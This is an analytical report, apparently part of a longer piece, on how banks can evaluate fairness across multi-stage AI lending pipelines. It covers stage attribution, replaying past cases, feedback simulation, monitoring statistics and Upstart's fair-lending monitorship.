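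A bank can choose the right outcome and still pursue it badly. The FCA worried that firms would cancel or suspend the cards of everyone in persistent debt, including people willing to agree a repayment plan. A bank could also lower its rate of persistent debt by refusing cards to everyone with a low income.

The case is invented, but persistent card debt is common. StepChange, a UK debt charity, estimates from a survey of 6,402 adults that 2.5 million people in the UK are in it. In the US, the CFPB defines it slightly differently, as interest and fees making up at least half of a customer's payments in a year. By that definition, the rate rose from 9.9% in 2022 to 13%, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Trends and Takeaways from the 2025 Credit CARD Act Report* (2026).

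### The firm can foresee, explain and correct

The institutional definition suits Maya's case because the bank can see that she is still in debt without using a fairness formula. The bank could foresee this result, since its underwriting model predicted years of interest. It could explain the result by showing her how little of each payment reduces the debt. It could also correct the result. By the FCA's figures, Maya would pay £1,576 in interest instead of £4,192 if she kept paying a fixed £74 a month.

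*AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) suggests a more systematic approach to foresight, in which a firm looks for any sequence of correct steps that ends in an unacceptable state. The firm maps the steps with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between states as events happen. A bank that did this for credit cards might find that a customer who always pays the minimum qualifies for a higher limit, borrows more, and then pays a larger minimum. No single step breaks a rule, so checking each decision separately would miss the loop. The search would flag it only if someone had already marked persistent debt as unacceptable.

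In StepChange's survey, 44% of cardholders in persistent debt had been offered a limit increase within the past year, about the same share as other cardholders. UK firms have agreed not to raise limits for customers in persistent debt, but a firm may have made the offer before it spotted the problem, or the offer may have come from a different lender.

The weakness of the institutional definition is that a firm can produce the evidence without helping anyone. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose that banks keep a register of their AI agents, a map of how the agents depend on one another, and logs of every intervention, so that outsiders can judge a bank's control by evidence instead of trust. They also warn that human oversight can become "ceremonial". A credit analyst who hasn't made a lending decision for years can't usefully review an agent's decisions, even if she signs every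 file. They propose measuring reviewers' skill before automation and retesting it regularly on realistic cases.

Under UK credit card rules, a firm can complete the required steps while the harm continues. After 18 months of persistent debt, a lender must notify the customer and encourage her to pay more. It doesn't have to step in until 36 months, by which time Maya would have paid about £1,330 in interest and would still owe about £2,090. StepChange, which campaigns for stricter rules, credits the current ones with moving some customers out of long-term debt and connecting others with support. But the FCA estimates that the share of UK adults in persistent debt fell from 6% when the rules began to 4% in 2022, then rose to 5% by 2024. These figures don't separate the effect of the rules from that of rising living costs. Lenders still have a clear incentive to do the minimum, because the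 FCA found in 2017 that customers in persistent debt were profitable, paying about £2.50 in interest and charges for every £1 they repaid.

A supervisor could make paperwork less rewarding by testing the ability directly. It might pick a few customers like Maya at random, ask the bank to explain how each one got into debt, and check a year later whether those customers owe less.

### Which other properties compose?

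Combining fair models doesn't guarantee a fair system, partly because fairness depends on who is left at each stage. Some other properties do carry over from the components to the system. If no component takes nationality as an input, the system doesn't use nationality directly, although it may still use proxies such as postcode. This no longer holds if even one component uses nationality, as in the money-laundering example.

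Limits on each model's errors also limit the errors of the whole system. If the fraud screen wrongly turns away at most 2% of the good borrowers who reach it, and the credit model at most 5%, the two together wrongly turn away at most 7%, however their errors are related. But this limit doesn't show whether most of the good borrowers turned away belong to one group.

Privacy losses under differential privacy also add up because of how they are defined. If a release has a privacy loss of *ε*, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. A loss of 0.5 allows a factor of 1.65, and a loss of 0.3 allows 1.35. These factors multiply for someone who sees both releases, so the combined factor is at most 1.65 × 1.35, or about 2.23, which corresponds to a loss of 0.8.

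This guarantee suits statistics and models that a bank builds from many customers' records. It can't apply to the decision on Ana's application, which has to depend on her record. A vendor may get the mathematics or the software wrong, and *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives official US guidance on checking vendors' claims. A bank may also have to choose between privacy and other properties. Kurshan and colleagues cite a result that exact fairness is impossible under differential privacy.

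A system of AI agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe on its own. Suppose one agent can change a customer's registered phone number, and another can send a payment once someone confirms it with a code sent to that phone. Neither can steal money alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this can happen whenever a forbidden ability requires two others at once. The proof is deliberately simple, and banks have long separated duties among their staff for the same reason. It means that listing what each agent can do alone doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

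Testing the agents in pairs isn't enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) took sets of three updates to the software around AI agents and tested every combination within each set. In some sets, each update was safe alone and with either of the others, but all three together caused a violation. Ten updates make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a bank could rarely test every combination.

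Whether a decision can be explained depends partly on the single model and partly on the whole system. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed at the US bank Wells Fargo, for explaining a credit refusal based on one model of default. The method takes the difference between the applicant's result and a comparison result and divides it among the model's inputs, so that the parts add up to the whole difference. This works well if that model made the decision. But if its main input is another firm's score, the explanation may only be that the applicant's credit score was too low.

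A separate explanation of the credit score doesn't fully solve this, because Ana still can't tell how much each reason mattered to the refusal. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) shows how to connect the explanations. Suppose the bank's model puts Ana 40 points below a typical approved applicant.

1. The bank works out that 30 of the 40 points come from her credit score, 6 from her income and 4 from her fraud score.
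2. The credit bureau finds that her credit score is 60 points below the typical one, with 45 points due to her short history and 15 to a missed phone bill.
3. The bureau divides the bank's 30 points in the same proportions, which gives 22.5 points for the short history and 7.5 for the missed bill.
4. The fraud vendor does the same with its 4 points. The bank can now explain all 40 points to Ana in terms of facts about her.

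No firm has to reveal its model, but all must cooperate and use the same comparison applicants. Chen and colleagues tested this on public data about home equity loans, with fraud and credit models they had trained themselves. An explanation of the bank's model alone pointed to the fraud and credit scores. The connected explanation showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently she had fallen behind on a payment.

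The method is approximate, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be better suited to finding faults in models than to high-stakes decisions. It also explains only a score. If the marketing model did not select Ana and she never applied, there is no refusal to explain.

### The case for judging each model

Judging models one at a time is still useful, even though so many properties don't compose, because component tests have practical advantages that none of the other definitions can match. A fraud team can measure its error rate this week with its own data. The result has an owner who can fix or withdraw the model. The team can also run many of the tests before launch. By contrast, it takes 18 months to find out whether Maya is still in debt after 18 months, and by then thousands of other customers may be in the same position.

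Component tests also find faults that final outcomes hide. In the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, an acceptable overall ratio hid unfavourable models. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue for judging whole systems, but they still regard tests of individual models as useful, though incomplete.

For an outside vendor, it may only make sense to judge responsibility at the level of the single model. A company that sells a fraud score to fifty banks can't know each bank's prices or cut-offs. But it can state how often the score is wrong for different groups, and each bank can use those figures when it tests its own pipeline.

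The tests are most useful when the bank works out each team's target from the result it wants for the whole system. For pass-rate ratios, the bank can set these targets using the multiplication rule, as long as every team counts the same kind of person among those who reach its stage. Each team can then build to its target without seeing the other teams' models.

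## How can a whole decision pipeline be evaluated?

Each team's target rests on assumptions that may be wrong, so someone still has to check the pipeline's final output. A bank can do this in eight steps.

1. Draw a map of how the models, rules and people depend on one another.
2. Fix the population at the point where people enter the pipeline.
3. Choose the outcome and the threshold.
4. Run the end-to-end test.
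5. Attribute any gap to the stages.
6. Replay past cases with one stage changed.
7. Simulate how today's decisions affect later ones.
8. Monitor the pipeline in use.

The three-stage lender with an overall ratio of 0.77 can serve as the example for most of them.

### Drawing the map

The map should show every model, written rule and human decision that can affect a customer, and what passes between them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues would also record the models, data, tools and feedback signals that components share. Without these, the map would miss links between components that affect the same customer but never exchange anything.

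The map should also mark where protected characteristics enter. For the bank that Ramadan and colleagues describe, it would show nationality going into the money-laundering check and the resulting score going into the credit model. It should mark proxies such as postcodes, surnames and occupations too, although *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) points out that it isn't clear how best to measure their connection to a protected characteristic.

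A map of the pipeline should show the people who can overrule a model separately from the model itself. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) offers a set of questions, called "pipeline cards", about whether a prediction directly becomes the decision, where people come in, and how much freedom they have to depart from the prediction. To answer these questions from data, a bank needs a log of what the model recommended, what the reviewer decided and why. If it keeps only the final decision, it can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or the reviewer.

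A map is wrong if it leaves something out, such as a spreadsheet that one branch uses to reorder its applications, or the inner workings of a vendor's score. The bank can look for omissions by tracing a random sample of finished applications through its logs and checking whether any took a route that isn't on the map.

### Fixing the population

The bank next decides whom to count, and this choice alone can determine whether it passes. In the table's example, the bank considered 100,000 people from group A and 125,000 from group B for a mailing to get its 10,000 applicants from each.

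| Where the count starts | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People considered for the mailing | 4,704 of 100,000 | 3,617 of 125,000 | 0.62 |
| Applicants | 4,704 of 10,000 | 3,617 of 10,000 | 0.77 |
| Applicants who passed the fraud screen | 4,704 of 9,800 | 3,617 of 9,400 | 0.80 |

The last ratio is 0.802 before rounding, so a lender that deletes the records of people who fail its fraud screen would narrowly pass. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), whose main example is prosecutors' decisions to charge arrested people, argues that processes with several stages have no natural starting point. A measurement that starts at one decision leaves out the earlier decisions that determined who got that far. A bank can't trace these back forever, but it can start with the earliest decision it controls and say so in its results. If a bank lends only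 by invitation, that decision is whom to invite.

This step needs an identifier that connects each person's records across the fraud, credit and pricing systems. Matching by name can fail more often for some groups than for others. The pipeline cards cite women whose records are split between a maiden and a married name, people with multi-part surnames, and a loading program that drops any record containing an accent.

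Timing can also distort the population. If reviewers take longer over thin files, a monthly report on finished cases will leave out many thin-file applicants. A safer method is to take everyone who applied in a given month and wait until all their cases have closed.

### Choosing the outcome and threshold

The verdict can depend on the threshold and on whether the bank measures approval, an affordable loan from this lender or an affordable loan from any lender. A bank should therefore make these choices before it sees the results. An analyst who chooses afterwards from three outcomes, three starting points and four time periods has 36 ratios to pick from and can probably find one above 0.8.

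*One Model Many Scores* (2023) proposes multiverse analysis as a defence against this kind of "fairness hacking". The analyst repeats the work under every plausible combination of choices and looks at the whole spread of results. If 30 of the 36 ratios are below 0.8, readers can see that the published one was unusual. The method doesn't settle which outcome matters, and an analyst can still leave awkward combinations off the list.

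The data used to measure the chosen outcome may be biased. A US hospital algorithm meant to identify the sickest patients measured sickness by health-care costs. Black, Naidu and colleagues recount that researchers uncovered the problem by comparing costs with other signs of illness, such as the number of chronic conditions, and finding that the relationship differed between Black and white patients. A lender that counts any rate below 15% as affordable could run a similar check. If group B's borrowers at that rate miss payments to keep up with rent much more often than group A's, the cut-off is a worse measure of affordability for group B.

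### Running the end-to-end test

The test is a short calculation and gives 0.769 for this lender. With 10,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to just under 0.80, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would run from 0.69 to 0.85, and the lender couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on.

The bank often doesn't know who belongs to which group. Analysts can estimate race from surnames and addresses, but the estimates contain errors. Suppose the method puts 10% of each group, chosen at random, into the other. The two groups then look more alike than they are, and the measured ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.81, which is enough to pass.

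Errors can also make the gap look larger. Suppose instead that the method mistakes 1,000 people in group B for members of group A because they live in richer areas, and that 600 of them got affordable loans. The people it still places in group B did worse than the group's true average, so the measured ratio falls to 0.70. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites a proof that common measures of disparity can't be determined exactly from such estimates alone, although analysts can calculate the range in which the true value must lie. If that range includes the threshold, the bank can't tell whether the true value meets it.

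A bank can compare approval rates directly, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes, but equal opportunity also depends on whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose that in both groups 90% of the people who got an affordable loan repay it, and that half of the other applicants in group A would have repaid. The lender then gave affordable loans to 61.5% of the applicants in group A who would repay. The same figure for group B depends on how many of its other applicants would have repaid, which the lender can't observe.

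| Group B applicants without an affordable loan who would have repaid | Good borrowers in group B whom the lender served | Ratio to group A |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56.0% | 0.91 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 45.9% | 0.75 |

Reject inference estimates the missing repayment outcomes of refused applicants by assuming that they resemble accepted applicants in some specified way. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on trading that reviews the same problem in credit, reports that Crook and Banasik (2004) tested this assumption and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

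The paper also describes a method that uses disagreement between decision-makers. If a bank assigns files to reviewers at random and one of them is more lenient, the bank can learn from that reviewer's extra approvals how some of the people whom the stricter reviewer refused would have repaid. But the method provides no direct evidence about applicants whom every reviewer refuses. For most lenders, a table of results under several assumptions would be more informative than a single figure.

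### Attributing the gap to stages

The three stage ratios multiply to give the overall ratio, so their logarithms add up to its logarithm. The gap can therefore be divided among the stages.

| Stage | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share of the gap | Share of the 1,087 missing loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screen | 0.959 | −0.042 | 16% | 172 |
| Credit approval | 0.867 | −0.143 | 54% | 592 |
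| Pricing | 0.925 | −0.078 | 30% | 323 |
| Whole pipeline | 0.769 | −0.263 | 100% | 1,087 |

A more obvious method is to replace group B's pass rate with group A's at one stage after another and count the loans each replacement adds. In *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, Mei and Lin (2026) explain why this gives inconsistent answers. They study errors in loan-loss forecasts, which also multiply several models' outputs together. They work at JPMorgan Chase but wrote in a personal capacity.

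In the simplest example, a firm forecasts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, for revenue of $32. The actual figures are $1 and 10 units, for revenue of $10, so the forecast is $22 too high. If an analyst corrects the price first, price accounts for $16 of the error and volume for $6. If the analyst corrects the volume first, price accounts for $10 and volume for $12. The $6 difference comes from the two errors acting together, and all of it is attributed to whichever component the analyst corrects first.

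The lender has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its fraud screen accounts for 154 missing loans if the analyst replaces that stage first, and 192 if the analyst replaces it last. Mei and Lin recommend either the logarithmic method or the Shapley value, which averages over every possible order. For this lender, both attribute about 16% of the missing loans to the fraud screen. The Shapley calculation is also quick, with each recalculation for 40,000 loans over 24 months taking no more than two seconds in Mei and Lin's tests.

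Attribution needs pass rates for both groups at every stage, and applicants must go through the stages in a single sequence. If a reviewer can reinstate applicants whom the fraud screen rejected, the overall ratio is no longer the product of the stage ratios. Percentage shares also become useless when the stages' effects nearly cancel out. With ratios of 0.8 and 1.24, the overall ratio is 0.992, and the first stage's share of the gap is about 2,800%. In that case it is better to report the two ratios.

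If an evaluation fills in missing outcomes with a model's own forecasts, it will find no error in that model for those cases. When a loan hasn't defaulted, nobody can observe how much the bank would have lost, so Mei and Lin set the actual loss rate equal to the forecast and attribute none of the error to the loss model. This is sensible for loss forecasts. But a lender that assumed its fraud screen was right about everyone it rejected could not detect the mistaken rejections it was looking for.

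### Looking for the cause inside a stage

The 54% figure points to credit approval but doesn't show what is wrong there. The bureau score might be distorted, the model might predict the wrong thing, or the cut-off might be too strict for applicants with little credit history. Pipeline-aware fairness is an approach to finding such causes. The "pipeline" here is the series of choices a team makes in building and using one model, from deciding whether to build it to monitoring it after launch.

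Black, Naidu and colleagues contrast this approach with the usual practice of taking a finished model and forcing it to satisfy a fairness formula. A pipeline-aware team asks which of its choices could have produced the gap, changes one, retrains the model and tests it again. Researchers studying tax audits found that a model predicting the amount of misreported tax selects very different people for audit than a model predicting only whether the amount is above some limit. A credit team faces a similar choice between predicting a missed payment and predicting the amount lost. Even deleting records with missing values can change how fair a model is, because it changes who is in the training data.

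The approach may also carry less legal risk in the US, because a team can use data on race to compare finished models without any of them using race in a decision.

Searching over only one design choice can be slow, as the case of the online lender Upstart shows. Under a 2020 agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP, the law firm Relman Colfax examined Upstart's lending model and found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. It then tried many combinations of input variables and found a less discriminatory model with somewhat lower accuracy, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black, Naidu and colleagues think that a search covering other design choices might have found a good alternative faster. This is plausible but untested, and more choices also mean more combinations to try.

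They also report that finding causes is hard even for people with training. In a class exercise, 37 students who had each taken at least one machine learning course heard a 45-minute lecture on the approach, then had 30 minutes to suggest causes and remedies for an unfair system. Many answers were too vague to act on. For example, the finance group blamed "biases of developers" for gaps in lending. The exercise suggests that a lecture isn't enough preparation, but one short exercise without a comparison group can't show how professionals would do with weeks to investigate and access to the data.

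The researchers then reviewed about 1,000 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 that dealt with a specific choice in building or using a model. Only 52 of these, or 17%, offered a way to measure whether a choice would lead to unfairness. Most of the work focused on modelling techniques and fixes. Few papers covered the decision to build a model, the choice of what to predict, or deployment, and none offered a technique for correcting biases that come from including people in the decision.

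Most papers also treated one problem as if it were the only one, although fixes can interfere with each other. One study in the review found that a sampling method meant to correct unrepresentative data can make a model less fair when the recorded outcomes are also biased.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *One Model Many Scores*, published in the same year as the review, adapted multiverse analysis from psychology to show which design choices affect a fairness measure most. *FairSelect* (2026) is a toolkit for testing fairness fixes one at a time and in combination. It can apply fixes to the data, the training process and the finished model's outputs, and it checks combined groups such as older women as well as single characteristics. Both tools cover the steps of building a model, so a bank would still have to connect their results across models owned by different teams.

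### Replaying past cases

To test a possible repair to one stage, the bank can rerun past applications through the pipeline with only that stage changed. Suppose it equalises the fraud screen so that 98% of both groups pass. Another 400 people from group B then reach the credit stage, and the effect of the repair depends on the decisions made there.

1. At the usual approval rate of 52%, 208 of the 400 get approval, which raises group B's total from 4,888 to 5,096.
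2. If 74% of these get an affordable price as before, group B receives 3,771 affordable loans, and the overall ratio rises from 0.769 to 0.802.
3. If the credit model approves only 30% of the 400, group B gets just 120 more approvals. It ends up with 3,706 affordable loans and a ratio of 0.788, still below the threshold.

The lower rate is quite possible. If the fraud screen stopped these people because they had recently moved and had short records, the credit model may score them lower for the same reasons.

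The share attributed to a stage does not predict the effect of repairing that stage. Repairing the fraud screen would remove its full 16% share only if the newly admitted people fared as well at later stages as those already admitted. Bower and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they find that a correction has the same effect at either stage. In their simulation, the variance of the result was also the same whichever stage was corrected.

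This can also change which repair looks best. Equalising credit approval would add 752 approvals for group B, but many of these people would be close to the cut-off, where rates are high. The table shows what happens if only a third of them get an affordable price.

| Stage equalised | Share of the gap | Ratio if the added people fare like the rest | Ratio if they fare worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud screen | 16% | 0.802 | 0.788 |
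| Credit approval | 54% | 0.887 | 0.822 |
| Pricing | 30% | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Under these less favourable assumptions, repairing the pricing stage narrows the gap more than repairing the credit stage, even though pricing accounts for less of it, because no later stage can undo the pricing repair.

Replay needs the exact inputs, rules and model versions from the time of each application. A credit report bought today won't work because it includes events that happened after the decision, some perhaps caused by it. The bank may also have no inputs for some stages. If it buys credit reports only for people who pass the fraud screen, the credit model can't score the 400 who failed, and the bank has to guess whether 30% or 52% is closer to the truth. It could instead let a small random sample of people who fail the screen continue to the next stage and see what happens.

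A firm also cannot rerun a human reviewer. It can ask reviewers to judge a sample of old files again without seeing the original decisions, but they may behave differently when they know it is an exercise. Even a perfect replay shows only which applicants would have got a loan and cannot show whether they would have repaid it.

### Simulating feedback

Replay treats each application as a separate event, but a loan or refusal can change a person's next application. A bank can't wait ten years to observe these effects, so it has to simulate them.

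*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this purpose and tests it on a lending system, using US credit-score data for Black and white people. The researchers varied the bank's policy, how much it valued successful loans relative to defaults, and how many credit-score points a borrower gains by repaying or loses by defaulting. This gave 768 set-ups. They ran each several times because chance affects the result, for 6,844 runs in total.

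Unfairness, measured by the gap in approval rates, was on average 3.2% higher at the end of a run than at the start. About 45% of the set-ups had an average increase of more than 5%, and about 17% had one of at least 10%. The bank's policy explained about 77% of the variation in the largest increase. Banks that only maximised profit did better on this measure than banks that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. This fits the earlier Google simulation, in which equal-opportunity lending widened the gap in credit scores, but it isn't independent confirmation because both build on the work of Liu and colleagues.

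The size of the score drop after a default explained only about 1.4% of the variation. Such a result is especially useful to a bank because it shows which unknowns need only a rough estimate. She and her colleagues stress that the tool is meant to show which choices matter, and that the model of the outside world needn't be perfect.

However, the tool can only rank the possibilities that someone has put into it. The results will be misleadingly precise if refused applicants stop applying, as women did in the simulation by Palit and colleagues, and the analyst hasn't included this. The lending study also simulates a single approval decision, not a pipeline with several stages. The number of set-ups grows quickly with more stages, since ten yes-or-no choices already give 1,024. She and colleagues reduce this number by sampling. For ten such choices, twelve well-chosen set-ups can include every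 pair of settings, though not every combination of three.

### Monitoring in use

An evaluation describes the pipeline as it was when the bank collected the data. Models, customers and the economy change, so the bank has to keep measuring. It needs a continuous record of outcomes by group, and someone with the authority to act on an alarm. Gaps in approval rates between groups show up within days, but it can take a year or more to see who defaults.

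The more often a bank runs a test, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If the test wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time and the bank runs it on twelve separate months of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that update a fairness estimate, with an error bound, after every event. In one version, the bound holds for all points in time at once, so the bank can check as often as it likes. The other version has a weaker bound that covers only one point at a time. The monitors rely on the system behaving like a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next event depend only on the current state. This assumption may not hold for a lender that keeps retraining its models.

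An alarm that checks each month separately can also miss a small gap that persists. A cumulative-sum monitor can catch it by adding up how far each month's gap exceeds a tolerated level. If the bank tolerates 8 percentage points and the gap is 10 points every month, the total is 2 after one month and 6 after three, which triggers an alarm set at 6. An alarm that required a single month above 12 points would not go off.

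De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a more general statistic, M₂, which compares the decisions a system makes with the decisions the bank expects. It equals 1 when the two distributions match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The formula is:

M₂ = 1 − (Jensen–Shannon divergence between observed and expected decisions ÷ ln 2)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions are from their midpoint. Suppose the bank expects to approve 60% of applicants but approves only 50%.

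1. The midpoint is 55% approvals and 45% refusals.
2. The observed distribution's distance from it is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.0050. The same calculation for the expected distribution gives about 0.0051.
3. The average of the two, divided by ln 2, is about 0.007.
4. M₂ is therefore about 0.993.

One applicant in ten now gets a different answer, yet M₂ is still close to 1, at 0.993. A manager who saw that figure on a dashboard would probably think all was well. The change is still easy to detect with a suitable alarm level, because if nothing had really changed, M₂ would stay above about 0.998 in 95% of samples of 400 decisions.

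The statistic has a more serious weakness as a check on fairness. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss harms that leave the monitored totals unchanged. Suppose two groups of equal size both had an approval rate of 60%, and the rates then move to 70% for group A and 50% for group B. The pass-rate ratio falls from 1 to 0.71, but M₂ stays at exactly 1 because the bank still approves 60% of applicants overall. If the bank records group alongside each decision, M₂ falls, but only to about 0.992. A bank with group data can calculate the pass-rate ratio directly, which makes the change much harder to overlook.

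The choice of "expected" decisions matters just as much. If a bank bases them on last year's results, M₂ measures change since last year, whether for better or worse. If last year's ratio was 0.77, M₂ will stay close to 1 as long as the bank keeps treating group B the same way.

M₂ may give early warning of violations. The researchers tested it in 200 simulated runs, half of them normal. Each run had 300 steps, with 400 decisions per step spread over eight types of action, one of which was prohibited. In the runs with a problem, the system shuffled its permitted actions for 70 steps before it began to take the prohibited action more often. A violation occurred when this action exceeded 10% of decisions. The researchers compared M₂ with a monitor that counted only prohibited actions, and set both to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the normal runs. M₂ gave a median warning of 65 steps before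 the violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor.

The design of the test largely explains this difference. M₂ could react to the 70 steps of shuffling, while the other monitor could react only once the prohibited actions increased. Both monitors eventually separated the problem runs from the normal ones perfectly, so only the timing differed. If harm began without any earlier change, M₂ would lose this advantage. In a real bank, harmless changes such as a new advertising campaign could also trigger M₂, and the normal runs did not test for this.

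De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the test "deliberately constructed" and do not claim that M₂ is better in general. They list simpler methods M₂ still has to outperform on real data, including cumulative-sum tests and the population stability index, a standard measure of how far a distribution has shifted.

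## What do lenders test today, and what does an audit of final outcomes show?

US lenders have probably tested algorithms for discrimination for longer than any other industry, because the law has banned discrimination in lending for about fifty years. Supervisors keep their examinations confidential, so outsiders know little about how the tests work. The best public evidence comes from interviews, a law firm's examination of one company's model with the company's permission, an audit of one lender's loans, and a state settlement. None of it covers a whole pipeline from marketing to collections.

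### How lenders choose which models to test

Black and colleagues interviewed people from dozens of organisations, but nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Everyone they spoke to at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. Interviewees said supervisors' regular examinations drove this work more than the threat of lawsuits. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its main lending rule, so lenders may have cut back on it since.

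The details vary, but the process typically goes like this:

1. The lender ranks each model by risk. One interviewee's rule of thumb was that the closer a model is to the consumer, the higher the risk.
2. Staff review the model's inputs for protected characteristics and close stand-ins for them. Some lenders keep a green list of acceptable inputs, a red list of banned ones and a yellow list of those that need more analysis.
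3. Staff run a full disparate-impact analysis on the riskiest models, such as those for approval and pricing.

For approvals, this analysis usually uses the pass-rate ratio. For scores and prices, lenders often use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. If group B pays 20% interest on average, group A pays 18.5%, and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points, the standardised mean difference is 0.25.

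Some lenders use weaker tests. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. If 8% of group A's past borrowers defaulted and 12% of group B's did, a model that predicts 8% and 12% will pass, no matter how few people in group B it approves. The past rates also depend on whom the lender accepted and what it charged them. Another lawyer's firm often runs no statistical test on models that use ordinary credit data, partly because staff aren't sure what they would change.

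Black and colleagues don't report whether lenders test their marketing, fraud or collections models, or whether anyone tests several stages together. Lenders may still run such tests. The published interview questions asked which models fall outside disparate-impact review, but not whether firms test models in combination, so combined testing may not have come up. The rule of thumb about closeness to the consumer leaves unclear how a lender would rank a fraud screen, which never sets a price but can end an application.

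### Upstart's model, stage by stage

At least one publicly documented test followed applicants through several stages. Upstart, the online lender, arranges loans for partner banks. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how a machine-learning model predicted each applicant's risk of default and early repayment, and a pricing engine turned the prediction into an interest rate. An approval engine then refused anyone whose rate exceeded every eligible bank's maximum.

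For the first quarter of 2021, the monitors compared Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants, and women with men. They considered a gap large if the standardised mean difference in scores or interest rates was above 0.30, or if the pass-rate ratio for approvals was below 0.90.

| | Risk score | Interest rate | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Worse, within the threshold | Worse, within the threshold | Worse, beyond the threshold |
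| Hispanic applicants | Worse, within the threshold | Worse, within the threshold | Better |
| Women | Worse, within the threshold | Worse, within the threshold | Worse, within the threshold |

An analyst who tested only the scores and interest rates would have found no large gap for Black applicants. A large gap probably appears only in approvals because a cut-off can magnify a moderate gap in averages. Pass rates don't multiply here as they did earlier, because nobody leaves the pipeline until the last step. To see the effect of a cut-off, suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve and group B's average is 0.25 standard deviations worse.

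| Group A approved | Group B approved | Pass-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.73 |

The score gap is the same in every row, below 0.30, but the ratio depends on how strict the lender is. Hispanic applicants, by contrast, had worse average scores but a better approval rate. This can happen because an average doesn't show how many people in a group are just above or below the cut-off.

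The pattern for Black applicants didn't last. When the monitors repeated the analysis for the third quarter of 2021, the gap in the risk score was itself above the threshold, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), so testing that component alone would have found the problem. The monitors add that large gaps for at least one group are not unusual in credit models.

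The monitors' test also left out part of the pipeline. Before Upstart's model scores anyone, the platform removes applicants who don't meet the requirements of any partner bank, such as a minimum credit score or permanent US residence. The monitors excluded these people because their task was to examine the model. They checked whether the requirements changed the mix of applicants and found very similar percentages for each group before and after. But even a drop from 10% to 9% in a group's share of applicants would mean a pass-rate ratio of 0.89 at that step, which is below the monitors' own threshold.

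They calculated approvals using the rules of one large partner bank, which accepted higher interest rates than any other. The ratio might well have been lower at a stricter bank, going by the arithmetic in the table above.

### How much accuracy a fairer model may cost

When a model shows a large gap, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most of the interviewees who described a search relied mainly on "drop-one" analysis. Staff remove one input, retrain the model, check whether the gap has narrowed, and repeat with the next input. The method works badly when inputs overlap. Removing income, for example, may change little if the model also uses job title, which carries much of the same information. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1%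 or 2% of the original.

The way lenders organise the work can also slow it down. Many keep data on race away from their modellers because they fear that using it would count as discrimination. One engineer said modellers would learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another firm gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can run it so they can't work out the underlying data by trial and error.

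Lenders disagree most about how much accuracy to give up. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, one measure of accuracy, rates how well a model separates people who default from people who repay on a scale from 0 to 1. An interviewee described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 because the existing model scored 0.50. That difference is 2%, but the same interviewee suggested that firms let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it.

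Upstart and its monitors never resolved this question. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the company adopted most of the monitors' recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected their standard for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the current model has a measured accuracy of 0.700, its real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.690 to 0.710, and a fairer model measures 0.695.

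- The monitors would accept the fairer model, because 0.695 is within the range of results expected from the current one.
- Upstart would compare the two models directly. Both models face the same difficult cases, so the uncertainty about the difference between them may be only 0.002, and a loss of 0.005 would then count as real.

Upstart's method is better at detecting a loss, but it doesn't show whether a loss of that size matters in practice. Oddly, the monitors' method would require a lender to give up more accuracy the less certain it is about its model's accuracy. The monitors still have good reason for their main worry, that a lender that insists on an exact match may never adopt an alternative. Developers optimise the current model for a particular measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. Upstart replied that it depends on outside investors who are very sensitive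 to accuracy.

### An audit based on profits

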